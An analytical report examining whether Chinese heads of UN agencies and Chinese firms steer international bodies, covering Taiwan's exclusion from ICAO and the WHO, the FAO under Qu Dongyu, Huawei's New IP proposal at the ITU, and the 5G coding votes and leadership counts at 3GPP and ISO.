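| ICAO, 2016 | Fang Liu (China) | DPP | Not invited |
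| ICAO, 2025 | Juan Carlos Salazar | DPP | Not invited |

In every row, Taiwan's status depended on which party governed it, because that decided whether Beijing consented. Chan let Taiwan in while China agreed, and non-Chinese heads have kept it out since China stopped agreeing. The cases are few, and they don't show whether a bolder head could have achieved more. But the claim that Liu's nationality caused Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO looks wrong, because China would very probably have got the same result with anyone in the post.

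Other member states gave China much of this. When some of Taiwan's allies first proposed observer status at the WHO, in 1997, the United States and most members of the Assembly's steering committee agreed with Beijing that only the Chinese government could apply on Taiwan's behalf. The EU's members said that the Assembly was the wrong place to raise it. The Assembly rejected similar proposals every year until China consented in 2009. In 2017, 11 of the WHO's 194 members tried again, and the Assembly dropped the item without a vote (Hong Kong Free Press, 2017). By May 2026 the debate had become routine. Palau and Paraguay spoke for Taiwan, China and Pakistan spoke against, and the item stayed off the agenda for the tenth year running, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*.

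Resolution 2758 gives agency heads a reason to exclude Taiwan, though it is less clear than China says, because it settles who represents China and does not mention Taiwan. ICAO adopted its own version in 1971, and the WHO did so in 1972. An agency head who invited Taiwan over China's objection would have to explain why the agency's version did not apply.

Lawyers disagree about whether the WHO's head could do that. Chen (2020) argued in *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly* that the Assembly's rules and past practice obviously give the director-general discretion. Steven Solomon, the WHO's principal legal officer, replied to such arguments that a director-general invites an observer only when members clearly support it, and that on Taiwan there were "divergent views". Talmon (2020), a professor of international law at Bonn, went further in *Germany supports Taiwan’s participation in the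 WHA as an observer*. He pointed out that the WHO's constitution lets the Assembly invite a country's national organizations only with the consent of its government, and argued that this must apply even more strongly to a part of the country's territory.

Talmon's argument works only if one already accepts that Taiwan is part of China. Chen appeals to past practice, but China had agreed to all eight of Chan's invitations. They show that a head can invite Taiwan when nobody objects, whereas Tedros faced objections. In 2020 the United States, Germany and six other countries wrote to Tedros asking him to invite Taiwan. Talmon noted that Germany could have formally proposed the item to the Assembly but did not. Western governments were asking an official to make a decision that they had little chance of getting from the members.

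Taiwan's exclusion is at most an unusual override in Stone's sense, because the normal rules produce it every year. China's informal influence is easier to see in the years when Taiwan attended. China decided when Taiwan could attend and under what name, and the agencies' officials then sent the invitations. The last WHO invitation, in 2016, reached Taipei days before Tsai took office and referred to the one-China principle for the first time, according to Taipei Times (2019).

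China still controls which individual Taiwanese experts can take part in the WHO's technical work. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal* (2026), Beijing said that it had approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO technical activities in the past year, and offered this as proof that Taiwan has enough access. Even so, Taiwan has more access at the WHO than elsewhere. Gian Luca Burci, formerly the WHO's chief lawyer, told Health Policy Watch that most UN organizations have "absolutely closed doors" to Taiwan.

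### Blocked accounts and a shelved inquiry

Other complaints about Liu's time at ICAO concern matters more clearly under her control. In January 2020, as the coronavirus spread in Asia, researchers and analysts wrote on Twitter that excluding Taiwan from ICAO was a risk to public health. ICAO's account blocked many of them, including congressional staff, as Axios first reported in *UN aviation agency blocks critics of Taiwan policy on Twitter* (2020). State Department spokeswoman Ortagus called the blocking "outrageous, unacceptable, and not befitting of a UN organization" in *ICAO's Outrageous Practice of Blocking Twitter Users Who Reference Taiwan* (2020).

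Salvatore Sciacchitano, then president of ICAO's Council, wrote the agency's reply to Congress. According to Axios' *In letter to Congress, UN aviation agency justifies Twitter blocks* (2020), he wrote that ICAO was committed to free expression but that false information on social media was a major challenge. He also admitted that the policy had "generated some misinterpretation" and said he had asked the secretary general to review it against the UN's social media rules.

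The same account had blocked critics of ICAO's environmental policies in March 2019 (Prindle Institute, 2020), a dispute in which China had no obvious stake. The pattern looks more like the work of a communications office oversensitive to criticism than the result of instructions from Beijing. Liu was in charge both times, though, and could presumably have stopped it.

The November 2016 cyberattack on ICAO, the worst in its history, is more serious. Arbec (2019), a reporter for Canada's CBC News, obtained internal documents suggesting that the attacker most likely belonged to Emissary Panda, an espionage group with ties to the Chinese government. The documents also suggest that four members of ICAO's technology staff tried to hide evidence of their incompetence, and that an absentee supervisor let them. Confidential sources told CBC that Liu had shelved internal recommendations to investigate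 the four and their boss, James Wan. All five still worked at ICAO when the report came out, according to the copy in Milénio Stadium. SecurityWeek reported that ICAO said the coverage contained many errors and that the gravity of the malware "has been greatly exaggerated".

*Inside China's Strategy to Reshape the United Nations*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, treats the case as evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort to influence the UN. The committee, which was set up to counter the party, says ICAO fired Wan in 2021 and prosecutors later charged him over an alleged scheme to sell Chinese combat drones to militants in Libya. Those charges are unrelated to the hack, and the documents CBC obtained describe employees protecting themselves. The published evidence doesn't show whether Liu, if she did shelve the inquiry, was shielding China or avoiding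 embarrassment for her own agency, as heads of organizations often do.

The motive is much clearer in a smaller case at DESA, the UN department that Chinese officials have run since 2007. In 2017 its head, Wu Hongbo, reportedly expelled Dolkun Isa from a UN forum to which he had been invited. Isa is an activist for the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. The committee quotes Wu as telling Chinese state television afterwards that "we have to strongly defend the motherland's interests". The decision affected only one man's access to one meeting, but Wu had the power to make it and gave a national reason for it. None of the allegations against Liu includes a similar statement of motive.

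### The FAO under Qu Dongyu

Qu has not filled the FAO's top posts with Chinese nationals. He is the only FAO official on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's list of Chinese nationals in senior posts at international organizations, and one of his deputies, Beth Bechdol, is American. The list does not cover the middle ranks, who do much of an agency's work. *The United Nations and China's Rise*, published by the German aid organization Welthungerhilfe, reports that diplomats think Qu probably coordinates closely with the Chinese embassy in Rome. It also cites a German television documentary's report that the embassy monitors the FAO's Chinese staff, but adds that it is less clear how far this goes beyond bad practice elsewhere in the UN.

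Critics think the Hand-in-Hand Initiative, an FAO programme that matches poorer countries with donors and investors, props up China's Belt and Road infrastructure projects. Welthungerhilfe finds that some of the programme's work, for instance in Panama, Laos and São Tomé and Príncipe, can be linked rather directly to Chinese interests, but says it's difficult to work out what China gains compared with other members. The charge is weaker still because the FAO had endorsed the Belt and Road as a route out of poverty before Qu arrived, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why does new Chinese head of UN food agency feed US suspicion?*

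Pesticides are a better example of a change under Qu. The FAO's official policy is that they should be used only as a last resort. In October 2020 it signed a letter of intent with CropLife International, the pesticide industry's largest lobby group. FAO's *CropLife International (CLI)* gives the aim as "sound management of pesticides", to reduce their risks and protect health and the environment. But a 2023 investigation by German public broadcasters concluded that Qu was using the FAO to serve Beijing's interests. China rejected the accusations. VOA judged its denial misleading, because the FAO under Qu had moved away from its policy of reducing pesticide use and entered partnerships with the industry, including firms linked to the Chinese government.

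VOA's conclusion about the change of policy seems sound, but it is much harder to show that the change was made for China. CropLife represents the whole industry, so Chinese firms would have shared any benefit with their foreign competitors, and a head with no ties to Beijing might have liked the deal too. The deal also didn't last. Bechdol confirmed in writing in May 2024 that the letter had ended on 3 October 2023, after the FAO had reviewed all such letters under its new rules for vetting private partners. PAN UK, part of a network that campaigns against pesticides, published the news and commended the FAO for not renewing the agreement.

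Western member states have had broader complaints about the FAO's leadership, and by July 2022 The Diplomat was describing a "multi-pronged diplomatic brawl" between the two sides. According to The Economist, many governments privately accused Qu of playing down the effect of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on food supplies, and guessed that he did so to spare Russia. The complaint is plausible, but the governments made it anonymously.

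The Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that audits UN agencies, had begun evaluating Qu's reforms when he asked it to wait until 2024. According to the House Select Committee, the unit suspended the work, which pushed the evaluation past his re-election in July 2023. Whatever his reasons, he was able to delay an outside check on his management by asking.

A head can do some things for his government with little effort. In May 2026 the FAO publicized, in *Director-General QU Dongyu*, a tour by Qu of modern farms in Xinjiang, where the UN's human rights office had found that China's actions "may constitute international crimes". A visit there by the head of a UN agency is useful to Beijing even if he talks only about crops. Within days he was in Tokyo to meet Japan's agriculture minister, so the trip was not arranged for China alone.

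### How far a head's authority reaches

All of these are single episodes. A proper test would compare how spending, hiring and contracts changed after a Chinese head took over with how they changed in agencies without one. The available totals are much cruder. The House Select Committee reports that between 2005 and 2023 the number of Chinese staff grew by 187 percent, but the UN's total staff grew by 131 percent. If Chinese numbers had only kept pace, there would be a little over 300 fewer Chinese staff across the system. The committee's figures don't show how many of them worked under Chinese heads.

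The evidence on money at DESA is better. China funds the UN Peace and Development Trust Fund with about $20 million a year, and the Lowy Institute study traced where the money went. From 2016 to 2020, the fund approved $22.7 million of projects for DESA, nearly three times as much as for the next largest recipient, the UN's counter-terrorism office. In the half of the fund devoted to development, more than a third of the projects approved since 2018 had "Belt and Road" in their titles. The head of DESA sits on the committee that chooses projects, alongside China's UN ambassador and two officials from Chinese ministries.

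This is the clearest case of a Chinese head being useful to China on a matter of substance, since he helps to award the money and his department then receives it. But it depends on the money being Chinese. Most UN money comes from other governments, which earmark much of it, so a head can't move an American grant for emergency food aid to a Chinese road project. Heads have more freedom with compulsory dues, although the member states approve the budget.

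The members also control how long Qu stays. In 2024 he proposed extending his time in office by allowing a director-general ten years in total instead of eight, but he had to take the proposal to a Council of 49 member states. The FAO said in its paper that the change would make the job "more attractive to highly qualified candidates" and bring its terms closer to those at the WHO and the International Labour Organization, according to Decode39.

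The rule against taking instructions from governments is the weakest limit, even though it is the one meant to deal with nationality directly. When an official and his government already want the same thing, the government doesn't need to send an instruction, so a breach is hard to prove.

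## The New IP proposal at the International Telecommunication Union

Huawei asked the ITU to start work on New IP, a successor to the internet's most basic protocol, while Houlin Zhao led the organization (2015 to 2022). The plan would have moved some of the most important work on internet standards from a body of individual engineers to one where governments have the final say. It failed even though a Chinese official headed the ITU. Chinese organizations later brought parts of the plan back under other names.

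### Two ways of making internet standards

A protocol is a set of rules that lets machines exchange data. The internet sends data in small packets, and the Internet Protocol (IP) sets the format of each packet and of the address it carries. Routers read the address to decide where to send the packet next. The internet uses many other protocols, but almost all of its traffic depends on IP, so a change to IP could affect everyone.

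The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains IP. It has no members or membership fees. Anyone can join its mailing lists, submit a draft or attend its three meetings a year. Participants are supposed to speak for themselves, not for an employer or a government. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) points out that many of them work for network operators and equipment makers, and that commercial interests influence the process. A draft advances when most participants broadly agree on it, preferably after seeing it work in real software. Almost all the paperwork is public.

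The ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, is an organization of states, but companies, civil society groups and universities can join as paying members. In 2023 a company paid 31,800 Swiss francs a year. Any member can submit a proposal to the study groups, where members do the technical work. Each study group has a list of "Questions" that define its work for the next few years, so a large new subject needs a new Question. ITU-T calls its finished standards "recommendations" because they are voluntary. Study groups normally approve them by consensus. Companies take part in the daily work on much the same terms as governments, but only states make the major decisions about how ITU-T is run, and states have the final say on recommendations with regulatory or policy consequences. Outsiders can read the finished recommendations but not the drafts.

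China has openly called for the ITU to have a larger role in running the internet. It argues that all states should have an equal part in this and that the existing arrangements favour the United States. The argument has some merit. The IETF grew out of a community of researchers funded by the American government, and China's technology industry was still small when the main standards bodies took shape. A government with few engineers has little influence at the IETF, but it is entitled to a seat at the ITU.

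### What Huawei proposed

The ITU received the original proposal, *New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019), on 10 September 2019. The ITU's record lists four sponsors: Huawei, the operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They wanted a "strategy transformation" of ITU-T, which would spend its next study period designing a new network with a new set of protocols. They had outlined what a new protocol should do but did not yet have one ready for adoption.

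In 2018, an ITU study group created a focus group, chaired by the Huawei scientist Richard Li, to consider what networks would need by 2030. The focus group described future uses such as holographic calls and remote surgery, and Huawei offered New IP as the way to serve them. Helping to define the problem gave Huawei an advantage in selling its solution, but the advantage was limited because the IETF judged the focus group's reports too unclear to justify starting work on new standards.

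One of Huawei's main claims was that today's internet is not reliable enough for some uses. Routers work on a "best effort" basis, which means packets wait in a queue and a router discards some of them if the queue gets too long. This works well for email but might not for a surgeon operating a robot from another city. Huawei said in its slides that remote surgery needs a delay of under 50 milliseconds, varying by less than 200 microseconds. It proposed that each packet carry a "contract" telling routers how to treat it.

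The problem is real, and the IETF began work on solutions in 1994 and 1998, but neither spread across the public internet. The obstacles seem to have been more commercial than technical. Competing operators would have to agree on prices and let one another see into their networks, and a new kind of packet would not make them more willing. Some of the goals also conflicted with physical limits. Light travels only about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so no protocol can deliver a one-millisecond response across an ocean.

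Huawei also wanted more flexible addresses. Addresses in IPv6, the current version of IP, are always 128 bits long, which the company thought wasteful for cheap sensors with little memory. New IP would allow addresses of different lengths, and an address could identify a person, a service or a piece of content instead of a device's place in the network. Huawei said this would keep increasingly varied networks connected. In its formal reply, *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020), the IETF objected that different address systems need complex translation between them, which Huawei had itself complained about in the existing internet.

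### The argument over control

The most controversial part was what Huawei called "intrinsic security". Routers in the sender's network would check that a packet's source address was genuine and add a code to the packet. Routers in the receiving network would verify the code and drop packets that failed. If a flood of genuine packets still got through, the receiving network could request that an agent in the sender's network cut the sender off. Each packet would also carry an encrypted value derived in part from an identifier linked to the subscriber's real identity, so that the sender's operator could trace the packet to a person.

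In March 2020 the Financial Times reported that New IP would include a "shut up command" and build authoritarianism into the internet. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, warned that strongly linking addresses to users could make mass monitoring much easier. The DNS Research Federation's *Standards* added that packets would reveal more about their contents and users to the operators carrying them. In China and several developing countries, the state owns or licenses those operators, so a government could use New IP to block particular people or content without shutting down a whole network.

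Huawei replied that it had designed no control mechanism and that scientists and engineers anywhere could join the research, according to CnTechPost's *Why did Huawei's 'New IP' encounter new problems?* (2020). Xu Zhijun, one of the company's rotating chairmen, called New IP a purely technical subject and asked people not to politicize it. The Internet Governance Project was also sceptical of the alarm, noting in *About that Chinese reinvention of the Internet* (2020) that the United States, Europe and Japan had all explored designs for a new internet. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that the research itself was sinister, but not to the objection to doing it at the ITU.

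Mueller and Yoo offer the best defence of the proposal, though they are not very impressed by it as engineering. The cut-off feature had an ordinary purpose, which was to stop attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic. Only the sender's operator would hold the key to the encrypted identity, and the encrypted value would keep changing to stop outsiders tracking a user. China also had little need of New IP for censorship, because it already controls its domestic internet through licensing, state-run connections and real-name registration. Chinese researchers had also built a similar system for checking source addresses on an existing IPv6 network. Mueller and Yoo therefore find an economic motive equally plausible, since the new features matched China's plans for industrial networks and Huawei's commercial interests.

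Mueller and Yoo are probably right that censorship at home can't explain the proposal. But their argument is about China's motives, and the critics also worried about what other governments could do with the technology. An encryption key that only the operator holds does little to protect a dissident whose government owns the operator. Mueller and Yoo concede that the cut-off feature was "ripe for abuse". How much abuse it would have allowed depends on details that Huawei never had to settle, such as whether an operator could refuse a request to cut somebody off.

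### Fifteen months in the study groups

ITU-T's advisory group considered the proposal in September 2019 and sent it to eleven study groups and the IETF for comment. The IETF replied on 30 March 2020 that it saw no evidence that the internet needed a "monolithic" new protocol designed from the top down, and that such a project would break the network into islands. It also claimed control over changes to IP and asked ITU-T not to accept proposals to change IETF protocols before the IETF had discussed them. The IETF was protecting its own role, and no treaty supported its claim. Standards bodies divide their work by custom, which the ITU was free to ignore.

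In July 2020 Huawei renamed the proposal "Future Vertical Communication Networks". This did little to reassure opponents, because the Internet Society, a non-profit group that supports the IETF's work, found the substance was the same. Study Group 13, which deals with future networks, postponed its decision on the new Questions until December. In November, each Question was amended to include a note saying that the work would not interfere with the current IP.

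Twenty-two European states, the European Union, two telecoms operators' trade associations and RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions, filed a joint paper opposing the proposal, *New IP, Future Vertical Communication Networks or similar proposals* (2020). They argued that the sponsors had not shown a need for the new network, that the IETF was already working on the same problems, and that the design seemed to rely on central points whose failure could bring down the network. They also argued that poorer countries had only recently invested in IP networks and would have to pay for another change. They concluded that discussion of the Questions should stop because there was still no consensus after many meetings.

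In December 2020, Study Groups 11 and 13 declined to take on the Questions and agreed not to discuss New IP again until at least ITU-T's next assembly, in March 2022.

The consensus rule helped the opponents a great deal, because 22 states are little more than a tenth of the ITU's membership. China's candidate won the 2019 FAO election easily even though 83 members voted for someone else. A large coalition of developing countries can win an election like that, but it can't create a consensus while a determined group of states objects.

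ITU approval alone would not have brought New IP into use, because operators would still have had to install the new equipment. ETNO, the European operators' association and one of the signatories, feared that its members would have to replace networks before they had finished paying for them. The ITU had already tried several times to develop alternatives to the internet's core protocols, and none had gained lasting use.

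### Whether Zhao's post made a difference

Zhao's position as secretary-general had no visible effect on the result, although his public support for Huawei and the Belt and Road had made the ITU look friendly to a Chinese proposal. Study group members made the decisions that stopped New IP, and a secretary-general has no vote in those groups. He could publicize a subject or encourage a compromise, but he couldn't remove European governments' objections or make their operators buy anything.

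His position may have helped China in less direct ways. According to Swissinfo, China has tried to use the ITU to promote its Digital Silk Road, the part of the Belt and Road that builds telecoms networks in developing countries. But having a Chinese secretary-general and making a series of submissions were not enough to overcome organized opposition to New IP.

### The successor proposals

Parts of New IP soon reappeared. The DNS Research Federation followed several of them through the study groups, as did Badran (2022) in *Internet Evolution Approaches at ITU-T*, a presentation for the Internet Society.

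| Date | Study group | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 13, future networks | "Polymorphic" networks that combine several kinds of addressing and routing |
| March 2021 | 13, future networks | Real-time holographic communication |
| September 2021 | 17, security | Security guidelines for services with guaranteed delivery times |
| July 2022 | 13, future networks | A "decentralised, trustworthy" network infrastructure |
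| October 2022 | 5, environment | Networks with fewer layers, as an environmental measure |

All of these were requests to begin work on standards. The DNS Research Federation sees them as a deliberate strategy to divide New IP into pieces that are harder to recognize. It also says that Chinese ministries, state-run firms and universities have taken over a campaign that private companies began. But private companies did not begin it alone, because the industry ministry was one of the four sponsors in 2019.

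The first claim is plausible but easy to take too far. The Federation counts information-centric networking as part of New IP. In this approach, users request content by name instead of from a particular machine, and the US National Science Foundation has funded research on the same idea. The IETF and other Western-led bodies are also working on faster and more predictable delivery. If every proposal with one of these aims counts as New IP, New IP will persist whatever China does.

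Some of the work also moved to the IETF, as the IETF had asked. Since July 2020 the IETF has received several drafts on flexible addresses and related ideas, although a side meeting on addressing in November 2021 produced no concrete proposal. Mueller and Yoo found by 2023 that Chinese participation in the IETF was growing and that China had become more willing to accept its gradual, industry-led way of working. If they are right, China stayed in the existing system after its defeat at the ITU, and the defeat may have led it to participate more.

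### Facial recognition and other standards that a country can adopt alone

New IP would have been of limited use unless much of the world adopted it. A standard for surveillance cameras can be useful with less adoption, since a city can install cameras on its own. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were drafting standards for facial recognition at the ITU.

Although ITU recommendations are voluntary, some developing countries adopt them as policy. This is sensible for a government with few specialists and too little money to follow the work of a dozen standards bodies. But it gives the drafters more influence there than in a country with its own experts and strong privacy laws. If a public buyer copies a recommendation into its requirements, the companies that wrote it will probably have suitable products ready. A recommendation on what a system should record about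 a face, or how long it should store the data, may also become a national rule with little public debate.

China can also spread its standards in these countries through its state banks, which offer generous loans for telecoms projects on condition that the borrower uses Chinese-made components. This equipment follows Chinese standards whether or not the ITU has approved them.

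## 5G and AI standards: influence through companies

European governments could stop New IP because states have a say in what the ITU approves. In the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standards for mobile networks, companies do the work and cast most of the votes. Chinese firms, above all Huawei, are among its most active members. Any influence the Chinese government has over 5G standards must come mostly through these firms, so it depends largely on how far they act for the state rather than for themselves.

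### How 3GPP decides

3GPP is a partnership of seven standards organizations, two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. A company that belongs to one of the seven can join 3GPP and send engineers to its working groups. The engineers submit written proposals, called contributions, and argue over them at meetings.

Under the current working procedures, which 3GPP (2026) put into effect in January, groups must seek consensus, meaning that no important part of the membership keeps up its opposition. Unanimity isn't required. If consensus fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast, so any coalition with more than 29 percent can block it. The chair can also declare a "working agreement" when a small minority opposes a clear majority. Work then continues on the majority's terms, but any member can challenge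 the agreement, and the majority must then win 71 percent of the votes at a later meeting or give way.

These rules give chairs a good deal of informal influence. Chairs judge whether a group has reached consensus and decide whether to hold a vote. When a group has to choose between two options, the chair picks which one it votes on first, and if three-quarters of the members would accept either, that one wins. Chairs must be impartial, but they are still paid by the companies that nominated them.

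A large company can register several subsidiaries, each with its own vote. In February 2024, 3GPP limited each corporate group to 16 votes, with no more than eight through any one regional partner. A year later it limited how many of a working group's three leaders could come from companies based in the same partner's territory. The limit is normally two, but after four years with two, it drops to one for the next four years. A company's territory depends on where it is headquartered, so a Chinese firm can't run for a leadership post as a European company by joining the European partner.

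Voting rights also depend on attendance. A company usually gets its vote at the second meeting it attends in person and loses it after missing three in a row. This favours companies that can afford to send engineers around the world several times a year.

### The choice of codes for 5G

In 2016 a 3GPP working group had to choose the error-correcting codes for 5G. Noise in a radio signal can turn a 1 into a 0, and an error-correcting code adds extra bits that let the receiver correct such errors. The simplest ingredient is a parity check. To send 1, 0, 1, 1, the sender adds a fifth bit, another 1, to make the number of ones even. If the receiver counts an odd number of ones, it can detect that there is an error but not where. With several overlapping checks, it can find the wrong bit from which checks fail.

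A low-density parity-check (LDPC) code uses many overlapping checks, each covering only a few bits. The receiver can run many checks at once and repeat them until they all pass, which makes LDPC codes good for moving a lot of data quickly. With a polar code, the sender mixes the bits in a fixed pattern. When the receiver decodes them one after another, some positions are very reliable and others almost useless. The sender puts the message in the reliable positions and fills the rest with values the receiver already knows. Polar codes work well for short messages.

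The two codes also differed in commercial value. LDPC was about 50 years old and its basic patents had expired, while patents on polar codes were still in force, according to ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes*. Huawei had been interested in polar codes since July 2008, when its staff first saw a paper by the codes' inventor, the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan. Xu (2018), *To the Explorers*, a speech by the Huawei chairman who later defended New IP, gives the company's account. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, led the support for LDPC. ABI found that patents on LDPC were spread across many companies, including Huawei, so Huawei would still have held relevant patents if LDPC had been chosen for every use.

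The group voted first on the data channel, which carries what users send and receive, and chose LDPC. The options were LDPC alone, polar alone, LDPC with polar, and LDPC with turbo codes, an older type. Only Huawei voted for polar alone, according to TechNode (2018). Lenovo, a Chinese maker of computers and phones, voted for LDPC alone, and most other Chinese manufacturers wanted LDPC with polar.

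In November 2016 the group voted on the control channel, which carries short messages such as instructions on when a phone may transmit. This time Lenovo voted for polar codes, and the group adopted them. The split made technical sense, given what each code does well, and it gave each camp a channel. Huawei got the one with far less traffic, but every 5G phone has to read control messages and therefore uses polar codes.

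This division has lasted. 3GPP's working paper *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025), where "AI" means "agenda item", takes LDPC and polar codes as the starting point for 6G.

### The attack on Lenovo

Almost nobody outside the industry paid attention to these votes until 9 May 2018, when the details spread on Chinese social media. People began calling Lenovo unpatriotic because it appeared to have helped an American company beat a Chinese one. The timing had a lot to do with ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had suspended its main operations because of American sanctions. Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018) quotes a commentator who said the affair had exposed China's dependence on foreign technology.

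Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, and two other executives replied in an open letter on 16 May. According to China Daily, they wrote that Lenovo had first voted in line with its existing technology and patents, and had then taken the development of Chinese industry into account. Huawei confirmed that Lenovo and its subsidiary Motorola had supported polar codes in the second round.

The anger was misplaced. If Huawei was the only company voting for polar alone in October, Lenovo's support would not have brought polar close to 71 percent. China Policy's *global 5G standards* reports that Lenovo's vice president, Huang Ying, also said many other Chinese firms had supported LDPC. Her statement fits TechNode's account if she was including firms that wanted LDPC alongside polar.

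Lenovo supported polar codes, Huawei's proposal, in November 2016, eighteen months before the backlash began. So a speaker in Washington, at an event covered by Defense One (2021), was also wrong to say that the backlash had made Lenovo change its vote to Huawei's proposal.

The affair may still have changed how Chinese companies vote. Sixth Tone's *China's Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* quotes Liu as writing that Chinese companies "should be united and not torn apart by outsiders". Any Chinese firm considering opposing Huawei now knows it could face a public backlash, even without instructions from officials.

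### Counting posts, proposals and patents

The figures for Chinese influence at 3GPP depend heavily on what is counted. CircleID's *China* (2018) repeats figures from the trade site OFweek, which credited China with more than 23 percent of the votes, 30 percent of contributions and 40 percent of lead projects. Even if all the Chinese members had voted together, 23 percent would not normally have been enough to pass or block a decision. EU Reporter's *Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in 5G contributions* (2020) cites a finding by the consultancy Strategy Analytics that Huawei and two European companies, Ericsson and Nokia, had made more significant contributions to 5G than the other companies it studied.

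The best study of leadership posts, Justus Baron and Olia Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), compares attendance with chair posts held at 3GPP, the IETF and the group that develops Wi-Fi standards. China's share of attendees had grown in all three, but its share of chairs was well behind. Huawei sent more people to each body than any other company and, unlike China as a whole, had more chairs than its attendance would suggest, as large companies generally do. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm also held many posts at 3GPP.

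*Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) examined whether people become chairs because of who they are or whom they work for. Using records of more than 2,700 3GPP meetings between 1999 and early 2019, it found that personal experience and expertise mattered most. Working for a leading company made no significant difference at 3GPP, but it did at the IETF, where participants are supposed to speak for themselves. Baron and Kanevskaia's research centre has taken money from Qualcomm and Intel, but both compete with Huawei and had no obvious reason to want a result that makes Huawei look less threatening.

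The finding is only partly reassuring, because Huawei has recruited far more people with a background in standards than any other company and will probably gain more chairs as a result. Some of these recruits are foreign experts, so a count of chairs by nationality could miss some of that growth.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover most other industries. In ISO, a country that runs a committee's secretariat organizes the committee's work and has some control over its agenda. China held 69 ISO secretariats in 2021, the sixth most of any country but slightly fewer than it held in 2016, according to *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023). By March 2025 it had 90, the third most, based on figures in *China's rise as a standards power*, a study by the Dutch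 think tank Clingendael.

| Country | ISO committees it takes part in, March 2025 | Secretariats it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 721 | 134 |
| United States | 562 | 92 |
| China | 778 | 90 |
| Japan | 665 | 84 |
| France | 651 | 82 |
| United Kingdom | 702 | 76 |

China takes part in more standards committees than any other country, up from 465 in 2005, but it runs only about one for every nine it sits on, while Germany runs nearly one in five. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) reports that China's leadership posts across ISO and the IEC have multiplied between five and 17 times over the past few decades. The increase looks large partly because China started with so few. The totals also fluctuate, and China's secretariats in the two bodies fell from 88 in 2019 to 75 in 2020. China's influence also depends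 on which committees it leads, since ISO writes standards for sewing needles as well as for self-driving cars.

Counts of proposals are even less reliable. Chinese companies submitted 830 technical specifications on wired communications to the ITU in 2019, more than Japan, the United States and South Korea together. But the Chinese government pays firms for each proposal they submit to an international body, and Sheehan and Feldgoise say this has led to many poor ones. Committees quickly reject many of these, but the volume slows their work and has driven some American companies out of the ITU's standards arm. A weak proposal can also be useful within China. Under WTO rules, members are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones, so if the ITU adopts a Chinese domestic standard, China can require foreign companies to follow it there as an "international" one.

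Patent rankings have a similar problem. A standard-essential patent covers technology that a product must use to follow the standard. 3GPP asks members to declare patents that they believe are essential "or potentially essential" as early as possible, often before the standard is final, and it does not check whether they are right. Companies have reason to declare too many, since a long list helps in licensing talks and failing to declare a patent can cause legal trouble later. If a company declares more freely than its rivals, its share of declared patents overstates its share of the technology.

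### State direction or commercial interest

Critics see these numbers as the result of a government plan. The Diplomat's *Is China Stacking the Technology Deck by Setting International Standards* (2021) describes a "state-directed two-track strategy" that includes placing Chinese nationals in important posts and influencing how Chinese companies vote. Much American writing cites China Standards 2035, a project launched in 2018, as the master plan. ITIF (2021), a technology think tank in Washington, links it to an aim to dominate the industries of the future. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe it as a research project whose recommendations caused so much bureaucratic infighting that the government never fully adopted them.

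The Chinese government treats standards as part of industrial policy, and central and regional authorities pay companies that lead the development of standards. A legal reform in 2018 gave industry associations a larger role, but the Clingendael study argues convincingly that this was meant to make a state-centred system work better, not to replace it. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ruhlig (2023) described the contest as one over standards and the underlying intellectual property. He warned that Europe could lose influence, and that it could also be hurt if politics split the standards.

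Huang, the Lenovo executive, said that the arguments at 3GPP are mainly technical and concern the interests of companies, not countries. Huawei and Qualcomm both had patents and years of research to protect. A private company in Huawei's position would probably have fought for polar codes even without government help.

Subsidies show that the government wants more Chinese participation, but not that it steers particular decisions. A payment for each proposal rewards a company regardless of what the proposal contains, and a government that was steering decisions would be unlikely to pay for submissions that committees immediately reject. Funding engineers and careful drafting is a more effective way to gain influence, because the people who write the first draft often shape the final standard. But this funding still helps companies pursue their own aims, unless the government also chooses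 those aims.

Instructions on how to vote would be much better evidence of state direction. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings were told they had to vote for Huawei's proposal. Such an instruction would break the rules of any standards body. They doubt this is common. They read comments that 15 American organizations, mostly industry associations, sent to a US government inquiry in 2021. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two others said the problem existed. The low number is encouraging but not conclusive, because companies with business in China might prefer not to complain in public.

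The 2016 votes are the best evidence against central direction. If the government ordered Chinese companies to support Huawei, most ignored the order in October. But those votes came before the attack on Lenovo and before American sanctions gave Chinese firms more reason to stick together, so a fair test would use contested votes since 2018. 3GPP's rules require groups to record each vote's result in the meeting report, so researchers could look for cases where Chinese companies voted against their own patents or products to help Huawei. Finding none would considerably weaken the case for state direction.

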